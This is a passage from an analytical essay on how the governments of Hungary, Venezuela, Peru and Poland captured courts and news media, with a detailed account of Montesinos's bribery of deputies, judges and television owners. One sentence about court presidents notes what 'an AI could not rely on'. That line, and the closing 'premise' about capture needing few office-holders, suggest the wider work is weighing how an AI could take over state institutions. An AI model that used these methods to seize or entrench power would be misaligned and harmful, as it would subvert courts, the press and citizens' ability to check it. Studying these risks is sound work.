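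A 90 percent rejection rate is weak evidence of capture. People who sue the state often lose in independent courts too, and the counts begin in 2005, so they cannot show whether claimants did better before the court was packed. The pattern of cases the government lost is stronger evidence. According to Un Estado de Derecho, a Venezuelan lawyers' association, the administrative chamber never ruled against the government in a sector it had called strategic, or on a matter a senior official had discussed in public. The figures on urgent orders also suggest capture, although public bodies made far fewer requests and may have saved them for strong cases.

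### Hungary's forced retirements

Hungary's ordinary courts had about 2,500 judges, too many for a government to choose one by one. Parliament lowered their retirement age from 70 to 62, and Hanelt and Vincze report that this removed 274 of them. They were only about a ninth of the judges but the most senior, and their departure opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies.

In November 2012, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary's lower retirement age for judges was unjustified age discrimination. The government had said it wanted to treat judges like other public employees. The Court observed that judges' retirement age had fallen by eight years almost at once, while Hungary was about to raise the general pension age gradually. Parliament then let the judges return or take compensation, but the new appointees stayed, and a former court president could regain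 the presidency only if it was still vacant. The Court treated the retirements as a wrong to 274 employees, so Hungary could comply by compensating them, even though the government had gained control of the vacancies.

András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, won a similar victory. The government had ended his term early when it renamed the court. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's court, ruled for him in 2014 and again in 2016 but did not put him back in office.

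### Court presidents and the cases that matter

Parliament chose Tünde Handó, a judge married to a prominent Fidesz politician, as the first head of a new National Judicial Office. She had a decisive say over who led the twenty regional courts and five appeal courts. At first she could also move individual cases from one court to another, but the government withdrew this power after international criticism.

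Court presidents had less conspicuous ways to steer a case. Each court sets out in advance how it will assign the coming year's cases, but its president can depart from the plan when a judge is ill or overloaded, and the parties have no remedy. Vincze notes that each exception is reasonable by itself. Assigning cases by hand was also an old practice in Hungary, where courthouses under communism had kept a few loyal judges for sensitive cases.

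The government only needed to influence a few cases. Vincze lists disputes about elections, the media, public contracts and freedom of information, most of which reach courts in Budapest because the central institutions are there. Prosecutors could keep some criminal matters out of court by not bringing charges. If a hostile judge got an important case, a higher court could overturn the ruling. So most judges could decide divorces and debts as they saw fit, and their independence helped the government because it had to satisfy the EU.

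Hanelt and Vincze based their account on sixteen interviews with current and former judges, a politician and other insiders, and they say this sample probably leans towards critics. Court presidents could influence judges because they controlled bonuses, workloads, assistants and permission to teach or work from home, but judges who wanted none of these were hard to influence. Several judges said that the presidents did not tell them how to decide cases.

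Some of that restraint disappeared under András Varga, who became president of the Kúria after a 2019 reform increased the powers of the post. Interviewees said that he shouted at judges over rulings he disliked and took sensitive cases, including ones about referendums, away from judges who would not write the expected decision. Some judges on the court still refused to write such decisions.

### Peru's judges without tenure

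Fujimori's government made judges easier to dismiss by using provisional judges in place of permanent ones. Under Peru's rules, candidates had to complete a course at the Judicial Academy before an independent council could appoint them to permanent posts. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Second Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (2000) found that the academy had not graduated anybody since 1992. The council therefore could not appoint permanent judges, and a commission created by Congress in 1995 filled the vacancies with provisional ones. The commission was meant to last about a year, but Congress kept extending its term.

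By 1997, Peru had 392 permanent judges and 1,053 provisional or alternate ones, with the second group making up about 73 percent of the total. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, explain that these judges were susceptible to pressure because they lacked tenure. Montesinos could also have friendly judges assigned to sensitive cases in the lower courts, and he bribed some judges.

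The government said it needed provisional judges to clear a backlog, and that those it appointed already held permanent posts at the level below. The Commission replied that nobody had evaluated them for the higher posts, and that the authorities frequently removed judges who ruled against the government.

The commission in charge of the judiciary used the same method on the Supreme Court, which had 16 posts, two of them vacant. It filled the vacancies with provisional judges and then created 16 more provisional posts, so 18 of the 32 judges lacked tenure. In December 1997, Congress gave provisional judges the same rights as permanent ones, including a vote for the court's representative on the National Elections Board, which would rule on whether Fujimori could run for a third term.

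Venezuela ended up with a similar system. The International Commission of Jurists (2014) reported that most judges there had provisional terms, and that a committee of the Supreme Tribunal could remove them at will.

### The ruling on Fujimori's third term

In August 1996, Peru's Congress passed a law interpreting the constitution's limit of two consecutive presidential terms to exclude terms begun under the previous constitution. This would let Fujimori run again in 2000. The Lima Bar Association challenged the law in the Constitutional Tribunal.

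Peru's Constitutional Tribunal needed six votes out of seven to strike down a statute, so the two judges who had worked for the government or stood for its party could together save any law. The other five tried to get around this rule in a case about a law that let President Alberto Fujimori run for a third term. In December 1996 they agreed to declare the law inapplicable to him instead of unconstitutional, which they believed required only a simple majority of the votes cast.

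According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Constitutional Court Case* (2001), one of the two dissenting judges then took the draft judgment from a colleague's folder, and a campaign of harassment began against the five judges in the majority. Two of the five withdrew their signatures, and in January 1997 the ruling passed by three votes to none, with four abstentions.

One of the three, Delia Revoredo, told Congress about threats and stolen documents. Congress set up a committee to look into her complaint, but it investigated her and the two colleagues who had voted with her instead. It accused them of answering in the whole Tribunal's name when they were asked to clarify the ruling, although the Tribunal had confirmed that only the judges who signed the ruling should answer. On 28 May 1997 Congress removed all three. The vote was 52 to 33, according to the Los Angeles Times'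 *Judges Who Opposed Fujimori Removed*, so fewer than half of the 120 deputies were enough. Peru's majority had spent three months building its case, but El Salvador's removed all five of its country's constitutional judges on its first day in 2021.

Only four judges remained on Peru's Tribunal, and Congress did not fill the empty seats. Striking down a statute still took six votes, so the Tribunal could not do it until Congress reinstated the three judges in November 2000. The government pointed out that any Peruvian judge could still refuse to apply an unconstitutional law in a particular case, but by then most of the country's judges were provisional.

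### Poland without a supermajority

Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in October 2015. Unlike Orbán's party, it lacked the supermajority needed to add seats to the fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal or shorten the judges' nine-year terms.

The outgoing parliament had given Law and Justice a real grievance. Shortly before the election, the old majority had chosen five judges, although two of the seats would become vacant only after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. In December the new majority elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in most of them that night. The next day the Tribunal ruled that the old parliament had lawfully filled three of the seats but not the other two, which meant that Law and Justice was entitled to choose only two judges.

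The Tribunal's president kept the three extra judges from hearing cases until his term ended in December 2016. His successor, whom Duda had appointed, let them do so. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel including one of them was not a tribunal established by law.

Law and Justice used ordinary statutes to change the other courts. After large protests in 2017, Duda vetoed two of three court bills, but he signed the one that let the justice minister replace court presidents for six months. In 2018 a law lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which affected more than a third of them, but the chief justice kept coming to work. That October, the EU's court ordered Poland to suspend the law while it considered the case, and parliament reinstated the judges by the end of the year. The same court had ruled on Hungary's retirement law for judges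 ten months after it took effect, when other people already held many of the posts.

Hanelt and Vincze think that Polish judges resisted more openly than Hungarian judges partly because the violations in Poland were easier to prove. Hungarian judges had little experience of organising, and many put their careers and working conditions first. In some courts they voted by secret ballot to re-elect presidents they disliked. One interviewee heard from colleagues that nobody else had been running and that the president would have got the job anyway.

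### What the rules left to people

A government that removes a judge by statute cannot be sure how the replacement will behave. Hungary's parliament kept Baka from becoming president of the new Kúria by requiring five years of experience as a judge in Hungary. His sixteen years on the European Court of Human Rights did not count. Péter Darák, who got the post, met the requirement but, according to Vincze, turned out to care more about professional ethics than about political expectations. Parliament then changed the law again so that it could appoint Varga, who suited Fidesz but had never worked as a judge in an ordinary court.

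The rules for court presidents also depended on trusted people. Vincze argues that Fidesz created these powers because it already knew who would hold them, and that those people understood what it wanted without instructions. The method involved few posts, but an AI could not rely on personal ties like those of Handó, who was a university friend of Orbán's wife.

Even Handó lost the leadership's confidence after she failed to overpower the National Judicial Council, a body of judges that supervised her office. The council later voted 13 to 1 against Varga's appointment as president of the Kúria, but its opinion was not binding.

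Courts also depend on officials to carry out their rulings. Venezuela's Assembly first tried to remove Arrieche in 2002, but the Supreme Tribunal issued an injunction that kept him in office until the new law. He appealed again in 2004, but the constitutional chamber turned him down.

In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings take effect when the government prints them in the official journal. In March 2016 the prime minister refused to print a ruling that struck down a statute requiring the judges to hear most cases in order of arrival, which would have put challenges to the government's newest laws behind older cases. The Supreme Court's judges and several city councils resolved to respect the Tribunal's unpublished rulings anyway, so for a time Polish officials disagreed about which laws were in force.

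## How broadcasters and newspapers were captured

Courts can stop a government only in the cases that reach them. McMillan and Zoido offer a reason why the news media may be a more important check. Someone who learns that the government has broken the rules gains little by protesting alone. They need to expect many others to protest too, which requires knowing that the others have also heard. When a popular television channel reports an abuse, each viewer can assume that millions of others have seen the report.

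In Hungary, Venezuela and Peru, criticising the government mostly remained legal. The governments targeted what an outlet needs to stay in business, such as a broadcast frequency, advertisers or an owner willing to put up with government pressure.

### Regulators and licences

In 2010 Fidesz created a Media Council to award radio and television frequencies and fine outlets that break the rules. Parliament elects the council's five members to nine-year terms by a two-thirds vote, and Fidesz chose all five. Members elected in 2010 could therefore stay in office through the 2014 and 2018 elections, whoever won them. In September 2020 the council refused to renew the frequency of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station critical of Orbán, over minor infringements such as late reports on how much Hungarian music it had played. A court upheld the decision in February 2021, and the station went off the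 air but continued online.

In Venezuela, by contrast, the president could appoint and remove the directors of the regulator, CONATEL, at will. The threat of dismissal keeps regulators loyal to the current government, though it doesn't protect them from the next one as long terms do.

CONATEL's best-known case concerned Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV), which in 2006 had 28 percent of the national audience, one percentage point more than its rival Venevisión. Chávez had a real grievance against both channels. During the attempted coup of April 2002, the main private channels barely covered the demonstrations supporting him, and when he returned to office they showed films, cartoons and soap operas. Owners and executives of several channels, including the heads of RCTV and Venevisión, reportedly met the president whom the coup briefly installed and agreed to cooperate with him.

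Chávez began threatening the channels' licences that June. In December 2006, before CONATEL had decided anything, he told the armed forces that RCTV would get no new licence and should start turning off its equipment.

The Venezuelan government had a respectable legal argument for not renewing RCTV's broadcasting licence. A 1987 decree had given existing broadcasters twenty years, which ran out on 27 May 2007. The decree also gave broadcasters who had obeyed the law preference for renewal, but the minister in charge of CONATEL, the telecommunications regulator, replied that the newer telecommunications law contained no such preference. RCTV had applied in 2002 to convert its licence under that law. CONATEL was supposed to decide within two years, but it took almost five and then closed the file because the licence was about to expire. The minister said RCTV had no right to a hearing because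 it was not being punished. He wanted the frequency for a new public station, TVes, which he said would give more people access to the airwaves.

TVes lacked the transmitters to reach the whole country. Several viewers' groups asked the Supreme Tribunal to let it use RCTV's, and on 25 May the judges agreed. The judges also accepted a case from other viewers who wanted RCTV kept on the air, but they again gave CONATEL the use of RCTV's equipment, reasoning that viewers had a right to a television service but not to a particular company's. One judge objected that the simplest way to protect the service was to let RCTV continue temporarily. RCTV went off the air at midnight on 27 May and, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Regional court orders Venezuela to reinstate RCTV on the air* (2015), was left with only cable and satellite.

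Four other stations' licences expired the same day, and CONATEL renewed all of them, including Venevisión's. The information minister had said in 2006 that some channels had improved their news coverage since the coup while others had not. After May 2007 every owner knew that keeping a licence could depend on news coverage, so the government needed to close only one large channel.

In 2015 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Venezuela had misused a lawful power. The court agreed that a wider range of voices was a legitimate aim, but only one of the official statements it examined mentioned that aim, and most of the others attacked RCTV's politics. The state had also never prosecuted the channel for its conduct during the coup. Stabroek News' *Rights court tells Venezuela to restore opposition TV* (2015) reports that the court ordered the government to return the frequency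 and the equipment, but Venezuela never did.

### Advertising, taxes and debts

Ministries and state companies buy advertising, and officials can choose where to place it. An outlet that loses this business usually cannot sue, because no outlet has a right to state advertising. Scheppele made a similar point about jobs in an interview with Krisztian Simon. She said that Orbán's government dismissed opponents from the public sector and warned private companies that they would lose government contracts if they hired them. These opponents could not sue, since nobody has a right to a public job and an unwritten blacklist is hard to prove. The risk of losing state contracts also gives companies a reason not to advertise in a critical newspaper.

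The Hungarian conservative daily *Magyar Nemzet* carried plenty of state advertising until its owner, Lajos Simicska, a former treasurer of Fidesz, fell out with Orbán in February 2015. The paper then lost that advertising, and Simicska closed it in April 2018, days after Fidesz won another election. Lost advertising was probably not the only cause. The editor, Gábor Liszkay, had resigned over the quarrel and started a pro-government daily that competed for the same conservative readers.

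Peru's government combined advertising with pressure over taxes and debts. McMillan and Zoido report that state spending on advertising rose by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999, making the state the country's biggest advertiser. In 1999 the government also let outlets settle unpaid taxes by running advertisements for its health agency. Two television channels owed a bank $13 or $14 million, and Montesinos persuaded the bank's managing director to refinance the loans in return for help with the director's own tax problem.

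Owners with debts like these had good reason to stay on good terms with the government. Fernando Rospigliosi, a journalist who wrote a book about the army's dealings with the press, testified that Peru's tax office was strict with the government's critics and very lenient with everyone else. A critic who owes the money has little ground to object to paying it, even if the tax office ignores the debts of a friendlier channel.

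### Friendly owners

Such pressure can also persuade an owner to sell. Globovisión, a Venezuelan news channel, was one of four channels that Chávez had publicly threatened to close. CONATEL fined it about $2 million in 2011 over its coverage of a prison riot, and its licence was due to expire in 2015. In March 2013 its main owner, Guillermo Zuloaga, who had left the country to avoid arrest, said that the channel was no longer viable and that he would sell it after the April presidential election. These problems would give any owner a reason to sell, and the government had caused most of them. A group led by Juan Domingo Cordero, an insurance businessman, bought the channel. The new owners softened its coverage, and several well-known presenters left or lost their programmes.

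In Hungary, businesspeople close to Orbán spent years buying up outlets and then, in November 2018, gave many of them to a new body, the Central European Press and Media Foundation. The Peninsula reported that ten companies donated their outlets. The Irish Times' *Pro-Orban media giant fuels fears for press freedom in Hungary* puts the total at some 480 newspapers, magazines, broadcasters and websites, while The Peninsula attributes a figure of nearly 480 to "some counts". Liszkay ran the foundation, and according to PYMNTS its board included current and former members of Fidesz.

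Competition authorities normally review mergers like this one. *Hungarian government decree hinders antitrust inspection of giant right-wing media holding* (bne IntelliNews, 2018) calls it the largest media transaction in Hungary's history. The foundation notified the Hungarian Competition Authority on 28 November that it was taking over four media companies. On 5 December the government declared the deal to be of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition law. The authority dropped its examination the next day (Hungarian Competition Authority, 2018).

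A court challenge changed the form of the authority's decision but not the outcome. According to the Hungarian Competition Authority's *The GVH cannot examine the KESMA merger* (2020), the Budapest High Court found in December 2019 that the authority had closed the case with the wrong kind of document and told it to start again. But the judges held that the government's decree applied even though the foundation had already notified the authority of the merger. The authority reopened the case and rejected the notification because it had no power to examine the merger.

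The Hungarian Government's *Statement by the Government Communication Centre* (2018) defended the exemption by saying that it was the twenty-first of its kind and that it would save the printed press, especially county newspapers. The earlier exemptions show that the government had not invented the power for this deal. But saving print does not explain why the four companies included one that ran a television channel, or why the foundation also received websites.

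Owners rarely give away a business, so at least some of these had probably been holding their outlets on the government's behalf. They could afford to do this. In the interview with Simon, Scheppele describes Orbán distributing state contracts among friends and relatives. Anyone gathering newspapers this way would need many owners who trusted them to return the favour.

### The channel owner who lost his citizenship

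Baruch Ivcher moved from Israel to Peru in 1970 and became a Peruvian citizen in 1984, giving up his Israeli nationality. By 1992 he owned 53.95 percent of the television station Channel 2, and two brothers, Samuel and Mendel Winter, owned 46 percent. The channel supported Fujimori at first, but its programme *Contrapunto* began to investigate the army and the intelligence service. In April 1997 it reported that army intelligence officers had allegedly tortured one of their own agents and killed another. A week later it reported that Montesinos had an enormous income.

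Ivcher later testified that in January the prime minister had offered him the equivalent of $19 million to meet every Friday and decide which investigations would go on air. He refused. In its judgment of 2001, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights set out what the authorities did next:

1. On 23 May 1997 the government issued a decree that let it cancel the citizenship of naturalised Peruvians. The same day, the armed forces publicly accused Ivcher of slandering them.
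2. In June the commission in charge of the judiciary changed the membership of a Supreme Court chamber and let it appoint new judges in Lima for cases against public bodies. One of them was Percy Escobar, who had received several disciplinary sanctions.
3. On 10 July the police chief announced that officials could not find Ivcher's naturalisation file. The next day the head of the migration office annulled his citizenship. The official gazette published the decision on 13 July, the day *Contrapunto* broadcast a report on illegal telephone tapping.
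4. Peruvian law let only citizens own television companies. On 11 July, two days before the annulment became public, the Winter brothers asked Escobar's court to cancel Ivcher's purchase of his shares. On 1 August Escobar suspended his rights as a shareholder and gave the brothers temporary control.
5. On 19 September Escobar entered the building with police, and the brothers took over. CEJIL, a human rights organisation, has published an account in which they immediately barred Ivcher's journalists, using a list that a notary had certified.

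Each step had an official document, but the annulment was unlawful. Samuel Abad, a professor of constitutional law, told the court that under Peru's constitution a citizen could lose their nationality only by renouncing it. A migration official had overruled an act signed by a president after thirteen years, although the law allowed only six months. The state had a duty to keep the file that was missing. Even the ban on foreign owners was doubtful, because the 1993 constitution gave foreigners the same property rights as Peruvians, but the Supreme Court had upheld the ban. Ivcher challenged the annulment, and Escobar rejected his petition too.

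The government needed a migration official, a judge and some police, and it could replace any of them who refused. The Winter brothers were harder to replace, because the judge needed someone to give Channel 2 to. The channel's former news director testified that the brothers had met intelligence officers several times in 1996.

Ivcher's family and staff kept fighting for years. In October 1998 his wife won the right to call a shareholders' meeting, and within two weeks prosecutors opened a criminal case against her. The head of imports at his factory spent nine months in prison on customs and tax charges.

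McMillan and Zoido describe the backlash against Fujimori. Protesters held noisy demonstrations in Lima, and Peru's bishops called the loss of Ivcher's citizenship "illegal and dangerous". The US House of Representatives passed a resolution condemning Peru. When the Inter-American Court took up the case, Fujimori withdrew Peru from its jurisdiction. The court refused to recognise the withdrawal and continued without him. None of this got Ivcher his channel back while the government was secure. The government restored his citizenship only in November 2000, as it was collapsing.

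Montesinos took over only one channel in this way. He won over the other private broadcasters with cash, share purchases or favours. McMillan and Zoido argue that the trouble the Ivcher affair caused Montesinos gave the other channels' owners bargaining power, since they knew he wanted to avoid repeating it.

### How far control of the news changed votes

Montesinos paid television owners far more than he paid judges or deputies. McMillan and Zoido use the size of these payments to measure how much each institution constrained the government. But the payments show only what he thought television was worth, and the owners were also richer than the judges and better placed to bargain.

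He had good reason to worry about television. About 95 percent of households in Lima had a set, while the largest serious newspaper, *El Comercio*, had some 600,000 readers in a country of 28 million. Yet Fujimori fell just short of a majority in the first round of the 2000 election, even with almost every channel on his side. In Venezuela, Chávez narrowly lost a constitutional referendum six months after RCTV went off the air. Orbán lost in 2026 even though the foundation's outlets supported him.

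These results show that control of the news could not guarantee a win, though each leader might have done several points worse without it. Its effect is also hard to separate from other factors. Fidesz won its elections after 2010 with help from friendly media, a divided opposition and election rules it had written itself.

A government can control a parliament with a majority of deputies, but to keep something out of the news it has to control every channel, because a single independent one can reveal what the others hide. Montesinos had not captured Channel N, a cable station owned by *El Comercio*. It had only tens of thousands of viewers because most Peruvians could not afford the subscription, but it was the first to broadcast the video of him bribing a congressman. Other channels later showed more of his tapes.

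The internet makes independent news outlets cheaper to start. In 2020 a businessman close to Orbán bought half of the company that sold advertising for Index, Hungary's leading news site. When Index's management dismissed the editor a few months later, more than seventy journalists resigned. Many of them founded a new site, Telex, with donations from readers, while the owners kept Index's name and archive.

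Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, argues that money from readers made some Hungarian news outlets more independent and helped them survive until the 2026 election, in which Magyar's campaign also bypassed the pro-government media. These outlets did the investigative reporting that public television would normally do. People trusted them, so during the campaign whistleblowers from the police and the army brought them allegations of abuse of power.

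## How Peru's intelligence chief bought officials in secret

Orbán kept his deputies in line by deciding who could run for Fidesz. Fujimori had entered politics without a party and had much less to offer, so his government paid for support. Montesinos, who was unelected and ran the national intelligence service (SIN), handled the payments. The army had dishonourably discharged him as a young officer on charges of selling secret documents to the United States, and in the 1980s he was a lawyer for Colombian drug dealers. McMillan and Zoido quote a Peruvian analyst who thinks he became powerful by linking a discredited army to a president with no organisation behind him. In Fujimori's first year, retired generals were already warning American intelligence officers that the SIN was in effect running the state.

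Montesinos also got rich, and investigators later traced more than $200 million to his overseas accounts. But McMillan told Felch and Montgomery, in *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe*, that he paid bribes as a means of control.

### The evidence and the prices

Researchers studying bribery rarely know how much was paid, but Montesinos left many records of his payments because he made people sign receipts and filmed them taking the money. McMillan and Zoido studied the years from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to get Fujimori a third term. They used transcripts of tapes covering 66 meetings, receipts obtained from a Peruvian journalist, and reports by congressional commissions, which had questioned Montesinos. They also interviewed former officials and the two chief prosecutors.

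The evidence has gaps because Congress had released only a fraction of the more than 1,600 tapes it held. Some witnesses had traded testimony for shorter sentences. Montesinos also liked to exaggerate, and told associates that each television channel took $2 million a month, which is more than the contracts show. McMillan and Zoido checked testimony against other sources where they could.

| Who received the money | Typical payment |
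|---|---|
| Opposition deputies | $5,000 to $20,000 a month |
| Ordinary judges | $2,500 to $10,000 in total, over an unknown number of payments |
| Supreme Court and Superior Court judges | $5,000 to $10,000, probably monthly |
| Judges on the National Elections Board | $10,000 to $15,000, probably monthly |
| Channels 2 and 5 | About $500,000 a month each |
| Channel 4, the largest | $1.5 million a month |

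The figures for judges are the least reliable. A former insider's book lists one sum for each judge without saying how many payments it covers. In an early draft, McMillan and Zoido treated these sums as monthly, which gave about $25,000 a month for a Supreme Court judge and up to $50,000 for an election judge. The published article relies instead on the receipts, which are mostly for $5,000 or $10,000. One tape shows Montesinos promising an election judge $10,000 a month.

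A deputy's official pay in 1995 was about $4,500 a month, plus the same amount for expenses. A senior judge's bribe was two or three times the official salary. Some recipients bargained. Montesinos recalled that he offered one deputy 5,000, the deputy said it would last a week, and they agreed on 20,000. One opposition deputy, advised by her husband, a mayor, negotiated for three weeks and got $50,000 a month.

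Most of the money came from the state. The SIN's secret budget grew more than fiftyfold in the ten years to 2000, reaching about $1.5 million a month. Operations and salaries took a quarter of that, and Montesinos could spend the remaining $1.1 million or so without explaining it to anyone. The armed forces and the interior ministry gave him roughly another $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash. He also took a cut of state contracts and collected money from partners in arms deals. His bookkeeper put the total flowing into the SIN at $8 million or $9 million a month.

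### Buying a majority in Congress

In the congressional election of April 2000, Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats, ten short of a majority. In April and May, Montesinos bribed twelve opposition deputies to change parties, which brought the government to 63 seats. He paid five others to stay in their own parties and inform on their colleagues. In all, he bribed 17 of the 69 deputies elected from other parties.

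The two spare deputies made the rest easier to manage. With exactly 61 votes, any one deputy could have threatened to leave and demanded more money. With 63, the government could lose two and keep its majority, so a deputy's threat would work only if two others joined in.

McMillan and Zoido estimate that the majority cost less than $300,000 a month (the early draft said less than $400,000). They list monthly sums totaling $180,000 for nine of the twelve deputies who changed parties and $62,000 for four of the informants. One of the other deputies apparently took no cash, only help with a court case.

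Montesinos also paid some deputies who were already on his side. The same list includes six members of Fujimori's party, who together received $103,000 a month, and a prime minister who confessed to an extra salary of $30,000. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori had to pay his allies because he had built his party from nothing. The payments also indicate that winning elections under a popular president did not secure everyone's loyalty.

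McMillan and Zoido guess that bribes to judges totaled about $250,000 a month. Receipts account for around $100,000 of that, and the rest is an allowance for 26 judges who reportedly took bribes of unknown size. Bribing television channels cost more than $3 million a month, and the largest channel alone cost at least five times as much as the opposition deputies.

Those comparisons would look different over a longer period. The deputies promised their support for a full five-year term, which at $300,000 a month would have cost $18 million. Channel 4's known contract cost $9 million and covered the six months up to the April election. Montesinos was paying for favourable news during a campaign, but he expected to need Congress for much longer.

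### Why television cost the most

McMillan and Zoido give two reasons for the large bribes paid to television owners, one of which is the owners' bargaining power. Montesinos needed 61 deputies, and it made little difference which ones. By their account, three of the five judges who decided a Supreme Court case were enough. There were more corruptible deputies and judges than he needed, so none could ask for very much. But he had to silence every widely watched television channel, so each owner could hold out for more.

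The other reason is that a broadcast makes it easier for people to protest together. Suppose that a crowd of 50,000 would bring down a president, and that police would arrest everyone in a smaller crowd. A million people each get an anonymous letter with proof that the president has broken the law. None of them can tell who else got a letter, so protesting looks dangerous and most stay at home. Now suppose the same proof appears on the evening news. Each viewer knows that many others have seen it, and that those others know this too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Viewers can now reasonably expect others to join them if they protest.

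In this argument, the ultimate check on a government is that many people may act together against it. Courts and opposition deputies depend on that threat, and they need publicity to use it. An honest judge who wanted to expose a corrupt colleague had little chance of being heard on television channels whose owners Montesinos had bribed, and his tabloids could smear the judge.

McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J). M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judiciary. Their claim amounts to this:

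V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

So controlling the courts is worth something extra to a ruler who already controls the media. It can also help a ruler who doesn't, although this argument implies it would be worth nothing. When Channel 2 turned against Montesinos in 1997, the government survived the reports, and a friendly judge helped him regain control of the media by taking the channel away from Baruch Ivcher.

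### Did the price measure importance?

Television owners were also richer than judges, which might by itself explain why their bribes were larger. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were heavily in debt, which is reportedly why their owners took the money, and that owners in better financial shape might have demanded even more. This reply is not very strong, because the debts could themselves explain the large payments. A company that owes millions needs millions before a bribe makes any difference.

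Montesinos's payments to the channels followed audience size more closely than the power to do damage. If any channel outside his control could expose everything, even a small one should have been able to demand a great deal. But Channel 9 got $50,000 for firing two journalists, and the owner of Channel 13 settled for business help and favours in court, which are hard to value. This fits the idea that he was paying for viewers, but it would fit equally well if big companies cost more to bribe than small ones.

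If the bargaining argument is right, the size of a bribe is also a poor measure of how important an institution was to Montesinos. If judges were cheap because many were willing, we can tell little from their price about how much he needed the courts. A majority in Congress may have been worth many times $300,000 a month to him, but he would still have paid no more than the deputies could negotiate.

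How Montesinos spent his time is better evidence. He said he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news, and measured how many minutes each channel gave to each politician. On one tape he dismisses *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and says he worries instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people. An owner's wealth cannot explain this attention to audience and airtime. He clearly believed that television mattered most, though he could have been wrong.

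### Keeping deals that no court would enforce

Montesinos wrote up his agreements like ordinary contracts, even though they were void under Peruvian law and making them was a crime. A deputy who changed parties signed a receipt, a letter asking to join Fujimori's party and a "commitment of honour" on congressional notepaper. In the surviving example of that commitment, the deputy promised to take instructions directly from the bearer of the document. Channel 2's contract called Montesinos "the Contractor" and set a penalty of 1 percent a day if he paid late. Nobody could enforce these papers in court, so the parties needed other reasons to keep to the deals.

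Montesinos's simplest way of holding people to a deal was to pay them monthly instead of all at once, so that anyone who broke it would lose the next payment. He also tended to pay somewhat more than he had to, so that people would want to keep dealing with him. He required what amounted to a deposit from the owners of Channel 2. At the start of each month he paid them $500,000, and they gave him a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, for the same amount. He would destroy it once the channel had done what he wanted.

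Shared guilt also bound people together, since both parties to a bribe have committed a crime and either can ruin the other. The recordings strengthened that bond by proving that a particular person had taken the cash. Montesinos told some of his guests that he was filming them. He had more private tapes as well, some from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras. Because he held this archive, his own president could not dismiss him.

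Montesinos also bought officials with favours, which left fewer traces than cash. One election judge negotiated jobs for his wife and son and payment for his daughter's studies in the United States, and Montesinos added a first-class plane ticket. He also controlled promotions in the armed forces, so he could reward officers without paying them. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

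Montesinos seldom used violence against prominent people, although he ran death squads that killed peasants and students. When a subordinate suggested threatening Ivcher's life, Montesinos called the idea madness. He may have held back partly because people who feared for their lives might have stopped doing business with him.

Montesinos needed to know whether people were keeping their promises. He tapped the telephones of allies as well as enemies, and 25 screens on his office wall showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as Congress, the courts and the presidential palace. He was dealing with more than 1,600 people, and few could have kept track of that many without records. McMillan and Zoido think some of the filming was ordinary bookkeeping.

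### How one tape brought the network down

Montesinos's trusted bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him giving an opposition deputy, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change parties. The tape reached two opposition congressmen, Luis Iberico and Fernando Olivera, and Olivera played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000.

Montesinos tried to hold the television owners to their deals. According to a reconstruction that McMillan and Zoido cite, he ordered them to play the story down and warned that if he fell, they would fall with him. He told Fujimori to be patient because they controlled the press. But Channel N, a small cable station he had never bought, showed the tape again and again. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford the subscription, where viewers could also see how many others were watching.

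Soon the other channels broadcast the video too. McMillan and Zoido suspect that the owners could no longer ignore a story that so many people had seen or heard about. An owner's silence had been valuable only while all the others stayed silent. Kouri then said on television that the $15,000 was a personal loan from the head of the secret police, which probably spread the news further.

Montesinos had controlled people with threats that worked as long as he never carried them out. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, he replied that he could "set the prairie on fire" with his tapes. Releasing them would have destroyed both him and his allies, so the tapes could deter a betrayal but not undo one. Within days, Fujimori announced that he would call new elections and not stand in them. Montesinos fled, leaving behind many of the tapes that had held his network together, and they became evidence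 against it. Some 1,600 people later faced criminal charges. Fujimori left on what looked like a diplomatic trip, and *The Permanent Coup* recounts that he sent his resignation from a Tokyo hotel on 19 November.

A tape like this does not always bring down a government. In 2000 an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings a bodyguard had made, in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate an election. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma outlasted the protests. He controlled newspapers and television, while the transcripts appeared on the internet.

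Fujimori was already weaker. Economic growth, his best argument, averaged only 1.2 percent a year between 1998 and 2000, and many Peruvians had been protesting since that spring against an election they considered rigged. When newspapers had reported corruption, Montesinos could deny it and accuse the reporters of something else, but the video showed him counting out the money. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, a later study, argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules helped to end it. For example, Fujimori still had to hold elections, voters gave him only 51 deputies, and Montesinos made the Kouri tape while buying the rest he needed.

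Bribing each extra official carried this kind of risk. The two spare deputies protected the government from blackmail in Congress, but they also increased the number of people who knew about the scheme.

### What Montesinos could not buy

Peru is good evidence for the premise that capture needs only a limited number of office-holders. The intelligence chief, who was unelected, directed Congress, the courts and most of television by dealing with a small share of the people in them: seventeen opposition deputies, a few dozen judges and the owners of half a dozen channels. Many acted for money, so they did not have to believe in him or in Fujimori.

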